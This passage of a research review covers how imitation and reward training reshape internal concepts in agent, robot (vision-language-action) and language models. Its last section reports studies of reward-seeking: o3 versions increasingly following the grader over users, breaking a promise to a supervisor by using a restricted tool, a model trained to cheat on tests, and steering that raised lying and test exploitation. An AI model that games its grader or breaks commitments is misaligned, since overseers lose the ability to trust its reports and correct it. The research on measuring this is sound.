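This worked only when the original model stayed frozen. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained the two networks together, the gate usually switched only once, at the start. The option-critic can collapse into one long option in the same way, so the problem isn't limited to training on reward.

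### Rewarding the codes

Finally, they used reinforcement learning to solve new sequences. Their method, internal RL, trains a policy to choose a code each time the gate opens. The frozen model then turns the code into movements. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning, which rewards the model's individual actions, and with several other methods.

| Method | Result on the new sequences |
|---|---|
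| Ordinary RL fine-tuning | about one success in a million attempts at the start, then no progress |
| Internal RL | highest success rate at the start, then learned to succeed at a high rate |
| Internal RL with a new code at every step | fairly high success rate at the start, but failed to improve |
| Internal RL with both networks trained together | stayed close to zero |
| CompILE, an earlier method for finding skills in recordings | failed |

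The new grid sequence had six destinations, and each was one of the four colour pairs. If every code reliably led to one pair, random choices would complete the sequence on average once in $4^6 = 4{,}096$ attempts. That is often enough for reinforcement learning to begin, and each success then reinforces six decisions instead of dozens of moves.

The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is somewhat uneven because the metacontroller had extra training on cleaner recordings. But the versions that switched at every step or trained both networks together also had those recordings, so the extra data can't explain the whole advantage. The ant's scores are relative to the agent that produced its recordings, and that agent completed only 70% of the new sequences.

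The system here therefore learned skills from prediction and learned how to combine them from reward. Its sequence model learned to represent where someone else was going, and its metacontroller used that representation to choose where to go. The Sokoban agent, by contrast, learned to represent its own future moves by being rewarded for them.

The name of a code such as "go to blue" is only roughly accurate, because the code influences where the ant goes but usually doesn't determine it on its own. Kobayashi and colleagues collected codes that were active when the ant reached a given colour, then switched them on partway through walks in other layouts. The ant reached the intended colour 36% of the time, compared with 23% without the code. For a change of destination that never occurred in the recordings, the rate rose from 10% to 24%.

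The close match between the gate and the labels is stronger evidence, but the labels describe the goals that the researchers gave the recorded agents. Every goal was a colour or a pair of colours, so nearly any skill the metacontroller could find would have an obvious name. If the recorded agents had pursued goals that people have no words for, the same method would presumably have found skills for those goals.

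## Robots: what changes when a vision-language model is trained to act

The ant's model learned about its surroundings and its movements from the same recordings. Most large robot models instead start as a vision-language model (VLM), a network that has learned from images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them. Engineers then train it further on recordings of robots, turning it into a vision-language-action model (VLA). This further training is imitation, without any reward, so comparing the network before and after should show how learning to predict actions changes its concepts. But the data also change, from images and text across the internet to recordings from a few kitchens and tabletops, which makes it harder to tell what caused any difference.

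### From answers to movements

A recording of someone guiding a robot arm to a carrot contains camera images, the instruction "pick up the carrot" and a series of actions. An action typically has seven numbers: three for the arm's movement, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. OpenVLA, an open-source model, splits the range of each number into bins and gives each bin a token that the vision-language model rarely used. It can then predict an action the same way it predicts words.

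π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, adds a smaller network called the action expert, which starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement over several steps. If $a$ is the recorded movement, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $a_\tau = (1-\tau)\epsilon + \tau a$ is a mixture of the two, the expert $V$ learns to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert V(a_\tau, \tau, o) - (a - \epsilon) \rVert^2,$$

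where $o$ stands for the images and the instruction. Neither method gives the network a reason to keep what it learned about pictures, unless the recorded movements depend on it.

### Colours and traffic signs

In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) compared OpenVLA with Prismatic, the VLM it was made from. They showed both networks photographs of cups, bottles and knives, asked whether the object was there, and plotted each network's activity at the object's name in two dimensions. The three kinds of object formed separate clusters in Prismatic but overlapped in OpenVLA. Two-dimensional plots can distort distances, so this result is only suggestive. OpenVLA's attention, which determines how much it draws on each part of the image, also spread from the named object to the background.

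A second test measured which knowledge remained after training. A simulated robot had to put a carrot on whichever board matched the instruction, such as "the yield sign". The carrot was always easy to grasp. Prismatic can't move a robot, so it answered questions about whether the board was present and whether it was on the left, in the centre or on the right.

| What the boards showed | Prismatic | OpenVLA | OpenVLA with the remedy below |
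|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 69% | 69% | 82% |
| Shapes | 59% | 40% | 48% |
| Odd and even numbers | 45% | 43% | 42% |
| Laundry symbols | 37% | 30% | 29% |
| Arrows | 47% | 26% | 24% |
| Traffic signs | 48% | 29% | 28% |
| Weather symbols | 62% | 32% | 27% |
| Public information signs | 62% | 24% | 30% |

If there were three boards, as the question suggests, a robot that ignored the instruction would succeed about a third of the time. OpenVLA did no better than that with arrows, signs and weather symbols. But OpenVLA, unlike Prismatic, could not answer in words, so it may still have recognised a traffic sign without being able to connect it to a movement.

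Kachaev and colleagues suggest that colour survived because it is useful for control and appears in the robot data, while the other domains were missing from those data. Usefulness for control and presence in the data are separate explanations. A robot told to put a carrot on the yield sign needs to recognise the sign, so that concept is useful for acting even though no task in the recordings required it.

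Linear probes showed a smaller loss. Kachaev and colleagues trained OpenVLA further on 1,400 demonstrations and tested how well a probe could sort photographs into 100 categories. Accuracy fell from 79.9% to 77.5%. OpenVLA had already been trained to act, so the drop measures the effect of further, narrower training.

Their remedy adds a second objective during this further training. A frozen image network, the teacher, produces a vector $z_j$ for each of the $k$ patches of the image, and a fixed projection turns the VLA's activity for the same patch into a vector $u_j$. The loss becomes

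$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{sim}(u_j, z_j),$$

so the network has to predict actions while staying similar to the teacher. Success rose in 12 of 13 unfamiliar conditions, for example from 74% to 83% with reworded instructions and from 43% to 58% with new starting positions. Probe accuracy rose to 82.1%, higher than before the further training. As the table shows, though, the remedy helped with colours and shapes but did little for most of the symbols.

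Simply freezing OpenVLA's image encoder failed, with success rates of 1% to 5%. This might suggest that acting requires different visual features.

### Losing track of the task

*Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied a concept used for acting, namely which task the robot is carrying out, rather than one used for naming, such as a colour or a sign. The study followed π0 as it learned from LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks with 50 demonstrations each. At seven points in training, it took the activity behind π0's actions from a middle layer and tested whether small networks could match that activity to the right instruction. A separate frozen text model represented the instructions, because π0's own handling of language was changing too. The matching networks were trained on some tasks and tested on others.

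The matching score, the share of matches that were correct, started at 62.7%. It fell sharply early in training, partly recovered and then fell again. π0's success on familiar tasks rose almost steadily, but its success on altered versions of the tasks rose and then fell. Across the six checkpoints that could act, success on the altered tasks had a rank correlation of 0.943 with the matching score, which means the two rankings differed only in the order of one neighbouring pair. These results come from a single training run, and anything else that rose and then fell would correlate equally well.

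LIBERO's test scenes are nearly identical to its training scenes, so π0 can succeed by recognising a scene and repeating the movement that goes with it. CoinRun agents took a similar shortcut when they ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin. This kind of shortcut may explain why practising tasks makes them harder to tell apart. π0 had already learned to act from a large collection of robot recordings before this experiment, so its best score came from a network trained to act. This suggests that the narrow practice caused the decline.

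Activity also matched the instruction better in successful attempts than in failed ones. The failures could have caused the poorer match, since a robot that has dropped a spoon sees scenes that no demonstration contains.

Xu and colleagues then tried to preserve the grouping by task. During training, they split the activity into two parts, pulled one towards a frozen text model's representation of the instruction and left the other free to encode details of movement. On a real two-armed robot, success rose from 51.3% to 70.0% on familiar tasks, from 49.5% to 71.0% in unfamiliar conditions, and from 30% to 60% on new combinations of familiar objects and destinations. This is better evidence that the grouping matters than the correlation is, although the text model also brought in knowledge that π0 might have lacked.

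The study also weakens the case that acting requires new visual features. GR00T N1.6, a robot model from NVIDIA, was fine-tuned with its whole vision-language part frozen. In simulation it succeeded 59.7% of the time, compared with 36.1% for π0, which was fine-tuned with all its weights updated. The two models differ in many other ways, but a frozen encoder evidently doesn't always lead to failure, as it did with OpenVLA.

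### What the actions depend on

*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared how two models changed at each stage of training, using a similarity measure related to RSA. π0.5, the successor to π0, mainly reorganised its representation of text. OpenVLA kept its representation of text mostly intact and reorganised its representation of images. Learning to predict actions therefore doesn't change all models in the same way, though the study had no random baseline for the similarity measure.

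They also blocked the connections through which information reaches the actions. The table gives success rates on four groups of LIBERO tasks.

| Model and what was blocked | Long tasks | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, nothing | 93.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| π0.5, text to actions | 39.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| π0.5, images to actions | 0% | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5, text to actions and all exchange between text and images | 71.5% | 10.5% | 70.5% | 46.0% |
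| OpenVLA, nothing | 58.0% | 74.5% | 75.5% | 74.0% |
| OpenVLA, text to actions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA, images to actions | 1.0% | 16.0% | 44.0% | 32.5% |

In the fourth row, both routes are blocked, so the instruction should not be able to influence π0.5's actions, yet the robot completed 71.5% of the long tasks. It must often have inferred the task from the scene. In the Goal group, where all ten tasks share the same scene, its success fell to about one in ten. This supports the idea that narrow data let a robot do without the concept of a task. Blocking connections also produces activity that never occurred in the network's training, so the exact figures are less reliable. For instance, π0.5 completed none of the long tasks when Shi and colleagues blocked only the exchange between text and images.

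### Narrow data, odd formats and free weights

Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, attribute the losses to a mismatch between robot data and the data the VLM originally learned from. OpenVLA scored zero on ten of the twelve question-answering tests they used. One of the ten was MMStar, a multiple-choice test on which Prismatic scored 38.8. Random guessing would score above zero, so OpenVLA had probably stopped producing answers in a usable format, which makes its zeros weak evidence about which concepts it retained.

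To reduce the mismatch, Hancock and colleagues wrote movements as ordinary text, like "move forward by 4.2 centimetres", and trained the VLM Gemma 3 to produce them. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns only a small correction $BA$, giving $W = W_0 + BA$. For comparison, they trained a second copy in the same way on the same recordings, but replaced the digits with ten tokens that Gemma hardly ever used.

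| Test | Gemma 3 before | Actions as text | Actions as rare tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (university-level questions with images) | 46.0 | 42.7 | 45.9 |
| MMStar | 46.3 | 48.0 | 45.2 |
| TextVQA (reading text in images) | 68.9 | 64.9 | 64.2 |
| Picking up the item above Ash Ketchum | – | 60% | 30% |

Both versions kept most of Gemma's ability to answer questions, so that ability didn't depend on the format of the actions. It probably survived because training restricted how far the weights could move. The format did matter when a task required knowledge that wasn't in the robot data. The version with text actions found the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character absent from that data, in 18 of 30 attempts, while the other version found it in 9 of 30.

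A concept can therefore still be decodable after action training without guiding any action. This makes OpenVLA's failures in the carrot test harder to interpret, since the model may have lost the relevant concepts or kept them without using them.

Encoding actions can also discard a concept before it reaches the network. *Lost in Reconstruction* (Li, Jangir and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much robot recordings reveal about the verb in the instruction. The arm's motion added 0.059 bits to what the first and last images revealed, mostly for verbs such as "move" and "put". Common ways of compressing motion into tokens lose some of this information because they are designed only to reproduce the path accurately. Training the tokens so that a frozen VLM could also recover the instruction from them raised the robot's success rate from 42.7% to 71.9%. Some tokens came to represent particular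 kinds of action, such as flipping. Recordings of action can thus support human-aligned concepts that still images support poorly.

In *Enhancing Generalization in Vision–Language–Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested three remedies on OpenVLA, separately and in combination. In familiar scenes, its success rate was 35% with none of them, 50% with actions written as digits, 51% with questions about pictures mixed into the training data, and 56% with a frozen copy of the image encoder beside the trainable one. Digits and picture questions together gave 78%, and adding the frozen copy barely changed that. The frozen copy helped more when instructions were reworded. Success at picking up a can was then 85% with it and 63% without it.

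Mixing in other data doesn't always work. π0.5 was also trained on language and picture tasks, yet it did badly on most of Hancock and colleagues' question-answering tests. Other methods limit the damage directly. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) describes one called "knowledge insulation", which stops the action expert's errors from changing the vision-language part.

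### Putting the description back

If acting and describing needed incompatible weights, no single network could do both well. Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, tested this by merging π0.5 with PaliGemma, the VLM behind it. For each layer, they took the difference between the two sets of weights and split it into directions, each with a strength $\sigma_k$. They then learned how much of each direction to keep:

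$$W_{\text{merged}} = W_{\text{VLM}} + \sum_k \alpha_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_k \le 1.$$

The layer is the original VLM's when every $\alpha_k$ is 0 and the robot model's when every $\alpha_k$ is 1. PaliGemma answered 53.8% of questions about pictures correctly, compared with 8.2% for π0.5 and 48.7% for the merged model. The merged model completed about 90% of its LIBERO tasks, and π0.5 completed 91%. Learning only one coefficient per layer restored much of the question answering, but the resulting model completed only about 4% of the tasks.

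The merged model shows that most of the ability π0.5 lost was compatible with acting. It doesn't show that π0.5 had kept the underlying knowledge, because the merging method also used PaliGemma's weights. Aissi and colleagues also found that good captions needed only 16 directions per layer, while a success rate above 90% on robot tasks needed about 1,024. They conclude that the changes for acting are spread across many directions, while those that matter for language are concentrated in a few. The caption result is weaker evidence than it looks, because keeping only 16 directions returns all the others to the VLM's original values.

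### Robots trained on reward

Some VLAs go on to learn from reward, usually in simulation. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a comparison in which reward-trained models succeeded about 75% of the time in unfamiliar conditions and imitation-trained models about 55%. It reports similar results from repeating the training.

Reward training also seems to disturb older skills less than imitation does. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained a VLA by reward on one LIBERO task after another. On the Object tasks, success on earlier tasks fell by an average of one percentage point, and success on tasks outside the training set rose by 5.8 points. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that success on earlier tasks fell by about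 70 points when VLAs learned such tasks in sequence by imitation. Replaying some of the old demonstrations prevented nearly all of that loss, and a little retraining restored skills that seemed lost.

Reward doesn't explain all of the difference. Hu and colleagues trained a large pretrained model using reinforcement learning and LoRA, and forgetting increased significantly when they removed any one of the pretraining, the reinforcement learning or LoRA. They measured what the robot could do, so their results don't show how its representations changed.

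*The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) looked for the changes in the weights. Models like π0.5 refine a movement in several steps, and small components called timestep modules adjust the action expert at each step. Their output depends only on the step number, so at a given step it is the same for every image and instruction. On one benchmark, reward training raised π0.5's success rate from 42.2% to 89.1%. Keeping only the changes to the timestep modules gave 87.5%, while keeping only the other changes gave 49.4%. Results were similar on three other benchmarks, but another model, GR00T N1.5, needed both sets of changes.

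In π0.5, then, most of the benefit of reward required no new distinctions between scenes, because the model could adjust how it moved using the distinctions it already had. Oh and colleagues also found that reward changed these modules along far fewer directions than imitation did. But imitation also changed them along few directions when it was trained only on the few steps that reinforcement learning uses, so the difference was a side effect of the training procedure rather than of reward.

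The closest comparison of reward with imitation uses agents in games and simulated rooms instead of robot arms. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, trained copies of one VLM on four tasks, including Sokoban and searching rooms for objects. Some copies learned from reward and others from 2,400 expert demonstrations per task. They then asked each copy questions about the scenes, such as how many boxes it could see. Reward training raised accuracy by up to about 11 points, and imitation didn't raise it at all.

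Probes on the reward-trained copies found the change in the language model. In Sokoban, probe accuracy on the image encoder's output stayed between 21% and 24%, while accuracy in a middle layer of the language model rose from 48% to 64%. The language model's attention to the image also increased slightly. Adding a constant to that attention in the untrained model reproduced part of the improvement, so the untrained model was underusing information it already had.

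The results favour reward over imitation, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reward. The reward-trained copies generated 19,200 attempts of their own, including mistakes, while the imitation-trained copies saw the same expert demonstrations four times. Zhang and colleagues also report probes only for reward training, so imitation could have changed the representations in ways that didn't show up in the answers.

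### How much comes from acting?

Learning to act explains only a small part of the lost knowledge by itself. LoRA and merging produced networks that could act and still answer most questions about pictures, and π0's activity was grouped by task most clearly before its training on narrow data began. Narrow data, combined with weights that were free to change, explain the losses better. Learning to predict actions seems to reorganise a network, but π0.5 and OpenVLA changed in different places, so the model's design matters too.

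This conclusion is best supported for simple movements. Hancock and colleagues' robot couldn't rotate its gripper and took about six seconds to generate each set of actions. More dexterous control might require larger changes to the network and leave less of the original VLM intact.

A missing control experiment is to train two copies of a VLM on the same robot videos, with the same number of updates and all weights free to change, one to predict the actions and the other to write captions. This would settle much of the question. If both copies forgot traffic signs, the cause would be the narrow data, but if only the copy trained to predict actions forgot them, the cause would be that training task.

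## Language models before and after reinforcement learning

A language model still outputs words when it moves to reinforcement learning, whereas a vision-language model that learns to control a robot gets new data and new outputs at the same time. The language model first learns to predict the next word of existing text, then writes its own answers and is rewarded for the right ones. Researchers can compare the network after reinforcement learning with its earlier version and with a copy that kept learning by imitation.

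Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, describe both kinds of further training with one formula. For a question $q$ and an answer $o$ made up of tokens (words or parts of words), training moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{(q,o)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_t w_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\Big].$$

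In supervised fine-tuning, which is a form of imitation learning, the answers come from a fixed collection and every weight $w_t$ is 1. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers and $w_t$ depends on the reward. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model answer each question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If two of eight answers are right, the right ones get a weight of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, so reward can only strengthen answers that the model already gives sometimes.

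### Many new features from imitation, few from reward

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained copies of two Qwen models on the same 47,000 maths problems. One copy of each model learned to reproduce correct worked solutions written by a larger model, while the other learned by GRPO, with reward only for the final answer. The table gives the percentage of questions each version got right on a maths test and two tests outside maths.

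| Test | 4B base | 4B imitation | 4B reward | 7B base | 7B imitation | 7B reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths) | 26.0 | 68.4 | 77.0 | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.1 | 19.6 | 50.5 | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| SciQ (science) | 78.5 | 51.8 | 89.5 | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |

Reinforcement learning and imitation both improved maths, but imitation often damaged other abilities. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, the smaller base model did no better than the 20% expected from guessing. It did well on science, so it may have had trouble with the test's format, and reinforcement learning may have fixed that instead of teaching it common sense.

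To compare features, Shi and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layer of each tuned copy and its base model. They measured how far feature $k$ belongs to the tuned copy from the lengths of its two directions:

$$\mathrm{NRN}_k = \frac{\lVert d_k^{\text{tuned}} \rVert_1}{\lVert d_k^{\text{base}} \rVert_1 + \lVert d_k^{\text{tuned}} \rVert_1}.$$

A score of 0.5 means both networks have the feature equally, and a score of 1 means only the tuned copy has it. Most features scored about 0.5 after either kind of training. Imitation training also produced a substantial number above 0.8, and some near 0, which only the base model had. Reward training produced few at either end. A crosscoder trained on all three networks at once showed the same pattern, as did a Llama model.

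Something other than reward may have caused the difference. The imitation copy learned from another model's writing, while the reward-trained copy learned from its own, which it was already likely to produce. The learning rate, which scales each change to the weights, was also 50 times higher for imitation. A third copy that imitates its own correct answers at the lower rate would be a useful control. The crosscoders also used the penalty on direction length that can make shared features look exclusive to one model, so some of the "new" features may be old ones that imitation strengthened.

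Shi and colleagues also compared the 50 most exclusive features at successive points in training. With imitation, many of the same features stayed on the list, but with reward the list changed almost completely from one point to the next until near the end. They conclude that reward keeps reorganising features for longer than imitation does. But they trained a separate crosscoder for each point, and separate crosscoders need not number their features the same way. Small errors can also easily change which features rank highest when few differ much from the base model.

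### Switching features on and off

Shi and colleagues next looked for the features behind the improvement outside maths. They took five tests of science, medicine and common sense, and collected the questions that the base model got wrong and the reward-trained copy got right. They kept the features that were clearly more active in the reward-trained copy on these questions in all five tests, which left 50 features in the 4B model and 16 in the 7B model.

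Switching these features off made the reward-trained copies fail 14% to 46% of the questions, depending on the model and test. Setting them to a high value let the base models answer 13% to 56%. The effects were similar on two tests that were not used to choose the features. Shi and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the necessary knowledge, and that reward strengthened a small set of features that bring it into use.

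Shi and colleagues' choice of questions inflates these effects. The base model had got every question wrong and the reward-trained copy had got every question right, so any disturbance could only help the first and hurt the second. Most of the tests have four options, so a base model that switched from its wrong answer to another at random would be right a third of the time, which is about the size of several of the gains. The 56% on SciQ is clearly larger. Changing random features by the same amount would give a baseline, but they don't report this test.

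### One dictionary for thirteen checkpoints

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoided the numbering problem by using one fixed dictionary of features. They saved a small Qwen model at 13 points, from the start of GRPO training on maths to step 600. They then trained a single sparse autoencoder on activity pooled from all 13 versions. If $\bar a_f(t)$ is the average activity of feature $f$ at step $t$, its drift by the last step $T$ is

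$$\Delta_f = \bar a_f(T) - \bar a_f(0).$$

Only about ten features changed substantially. The largest drift was 0.013 in layers 6 and 13 but 0.060 in layer 27, near the output. Shi and colleagues' crosscoders covered only the middle layer, so they may have missed much of what reinforcement learning changed.

The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic signs, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps, while those that grew weaker responded to linking words and to the things and units in the problem. Models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters also gained mostly formatting features. Four reinforcement learning algorithms changed the features in partly similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.42.

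Formatting mattered because the model received reward only if it put the right answer inside a particular marker. In one problem about DVDs, the starting model worked out the correct answer, 7, but left out the marker and would have received no reward. After training, it did essentially the same arithmetic and added the marker. Du and colleagues therefore scored correctness and formatting separately. They also tried steering the starting model by adding the directions of the strengthened features to its activity, without changing its weights.

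| Version | Right answer, correctly marked | Right answer in any form | Any answer, correctly marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Before, with steering | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

Steering matched the effect of training within the margin of error, while random directions did not. This is good evidence that the formatting features caused most of the early gain. The middle column shows little clear change in problem-solving ability. The experiment doesn't compare reward with pure prediction, though, because the starting model had already learned to follow instructions.

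Du and colleagues measured drift at the last token of the question, before the model began its answer. A concept that the model uses only halfway through a solution could change without affecting the measured drift. They found something like this in a small set of features that support arithmetic. Removing these features from the reward-trained model lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 0.358 to 0.242. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by at most 0.008.

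The starting model also had the arithmetic features, but they became less active as it wrote, whereas they stayed active in the reward-trained model. Holding them at a fixed level in the starting model raised accuracy by only 0.06, compared with about 0.34 from reinforcement learning. In this case, reward seems to have affected when the model uses a concept it already had. Similarly, vision-language agents trained on reward learned to make better use of the information their image encoders already provided.

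Reward can also teach a model to answer without reasoning. In one heavily trained run, the model's responses to training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9, presumably because it had memorised the problems and needed to write only the marked answer. It still wrote solutions of normal length for new problems. CoinRun agents trained on only 100 levels took a similar shortcut.

### Narrow changes to concepts, broad changes to connections

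*Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) also found narrow changes after reinforcement learning, but it isn't fully independent support because three of the researchers had worked on the fixed-dictionary study too. The paper describes a concept by the region its examples occupy in a network's activity. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 750 steps of reinforcement learning left most of 18 mathematical concepts almost unchanged. The clearest exception was "minute" as a unit of time, whose region narrowed near the output.

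By contrast, training an image network from scratch to match pictures with captions moved concepts throughout the network. That comparison provides little evidence about how prediction and reward differ, because the Qwen model had already been trained and was only being adjusted. Its accuracy on new problems rose only from 51.2% to 53.6%.

Zhang and colleagues found broader effects when they measured connections instead of features. In a transformer, each block's output feeds into all later blocks. They estimated how much the loss would change if one block's output $O$ no longer reached a later input $H$:

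$$\Delta L \approx -\langle \nabla_H L,\, O \rangle.$$

They did this for four models of about 7 billion parameters, each before and after further training, using only questions that both versions of a model answered correctly and at similar length. In the three models that had learned from reward on their own answers, connections tended to become stronger on average, and importance was spread more evenly among them. On one maths test, average connection strength rose by about 7% in a DeepSeek model and 13% in a Mistral model.

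The fourth model had learned from recorded pairs of better and worse answers, and its connections did not consistently grow stronger. Zhang and colleagues think the crucial difference is whether a model learns from answers it has just written. The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak, because only one model was trained on recorded pairs. In the labyrinth, however, the learning objective seemed to matter more than how the agent collected its data.

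The broad and narrow findings can both be right, because a network can send the same features through more of its connections. Zhang and colleagues also began with models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, while Shi and colleagues began with base models. If supervised fine-tuning had concentrated the computation in a few connections, reinforcement learning may have partly reversed that.

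### Does reward elicit abilities or create them?

The feature studies bear on a dispute about what reinforcement learning adds. As Du and colleagues summarise it, Yue and colleagues (2025) concluded that reward only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce. Other researchers found that even spurious rewards can raise accuracy by bringing out what a model learned from text. Wen and colleagues (2025) argued instead that reward encourages correct reasoning, and Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that long training extends the range of problems a model can solve.

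One way to test this is to let the starting model try each problem many times. Du and colleagues took 29 GSM8K problems that another small Qwen model, always choosing the most likely next token, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. They then sampled 64 answers per problem from the version before training. It solved all 29 problems at least once, and on average 23.5% of its answers were right. The model could already find these solutions before reinforcement learning, which made it find them more reliably.

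The result depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts is 47% for $p = 0.01$ but only 0.006% for $p = 0.000001$. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts nearly every solution would count as already available. A useful definition of a new ability therefore has to limit the number of attempts.

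Both sides could be describing the same process. Suppose a hard problem needs two unusual steps, and the model takes each of them once in 200 attempts. It will solve the problem about once in 40,000 attempts, so 64 attempts will almost never include a solution. But the model will occasionally solve easier problems that need only one of the steps, and reward can reinforce those successes. If training on the easier problems raises the chance of each step to one half, the model will solve the hard problem a quarter of the time. Training would then have given the model an ability that is new for all practical purposes, by making steps it already took more likely.

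Some of Du and colleagues' results suggest that reward training improves on prompting more when problems are harder. Putting worked examples in the prompt raised the base model's score on GSM8K from 0.396 to 0.748, close to the reward-trained model's 0.760. On the harder MATH-500, it raised the score from 0.360 to 0.452, only about a third of the way to the reward-trained model's 0.614.

Longer training also improved reasoning. After 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate, the share of right answers in any form reached 0.408, compared with 0.300 for the base model. The share of correctly marked answers rose much more, from 0.108 to 0.983. About 86% of the strengthening of features happened in the first 50 steps of the original run, so a short experiment would mostly have measured formatting.

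These experiments don't establish whether reward can create a feature that prediction never produced. Du and colleagues designed a synthetic test of this, with target features known in advance, but report no results from it. Their other experiments, like those of Shi and colleagues, used models with at most 8 billion parameters and fairly short training. Companies train their largest models with reinforcement learning for much longer and on far more varied tasks, which gives those models more opportunity to form new concepts.

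### Learning what the grader wants

Some of the best evidence from larger models concerns the concept of a grader, the process that scores a model's answers. This concept is somewhat useful for predicting text, because people write about exams and how to pass them. During reinforcement learning, a grader also scores the model's own answers, so the model can get higher scores by working out what the grader rewards.

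If the grader always rewards what the developers want, serving the developers and pleasing the grader produce the same behaviour. CoinRun had the same problem when the coin was always at the end of the level, and researchers moved the coin to separate the goal of getting it from the goal of reaching the end. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) similarly separated what the grader wants from what users want. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, and in the other set these preferences are reversed.

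If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often the model uses style $f$ when the grader $G$ prefers it and the other party $D$ prefers the alternative, the measure is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

For example, a copy might use the style in 80% of its programs when the documents say that the grader likes it, and in 30% when they say that users do. The 50-point gap would mean that the model tends to follow the grader's preference over the users'. The documents put the two parties in conflict because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might act as if users shared it.

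Højmark and colleagues applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions increasingly followed the grader rather than users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents put two of the other parties in conflict, the gap between those two changed much less across versions, so the trend isn't only due to later versions following documents more closely in general.

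They also tested a moral choice. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish its task without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

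Before it learned from any documents, the late version broke the promise about 87% of the time. The documents changed its behaviour mainly when they said that the grader valued honesty. Its honesty thus depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader, much more than the early version's did.

The method also worked on models with known tendencies. Højmark and colleagues trained copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and the measure identified the right party in short programming tasks. Another copy, which had learned to cheat on tests, had a gap of 86 points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a much smaller increase in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

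These results suggest that reward can give a concept much more influence over behaviour. But the early version of o3 had already undergone some reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show how a model trained only on text would behave. It also measures choices rather than internal activity, so the later version may have gained a clearer concept of the grader or only a stronger tendency to act on it.

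Two other sources examine activity inside the network. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes a direction in the activity of Qwen3.6-27B that separates prompts that tell the model to expect automatic grading from those that tell it to expect a human judge. Adding this direction to the model's activity changed how often it lied, acted violently or exploited flaws in its tests. The experimenters say they are unsure how to interpret this result. They didn't compare the model with an earlier version, so we can't tell whether reward produced the effect.

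Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two forms of one large model, reports that the model's awareness of the grader grew during training and was lower in ordinary use. Højmark and colleagues add that probes could distinguish tasks by how easily the model could exploit them for reward, and that this distinction also grew. Steering the model's activity away from the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the model was using its concept of the grader to earn reward.
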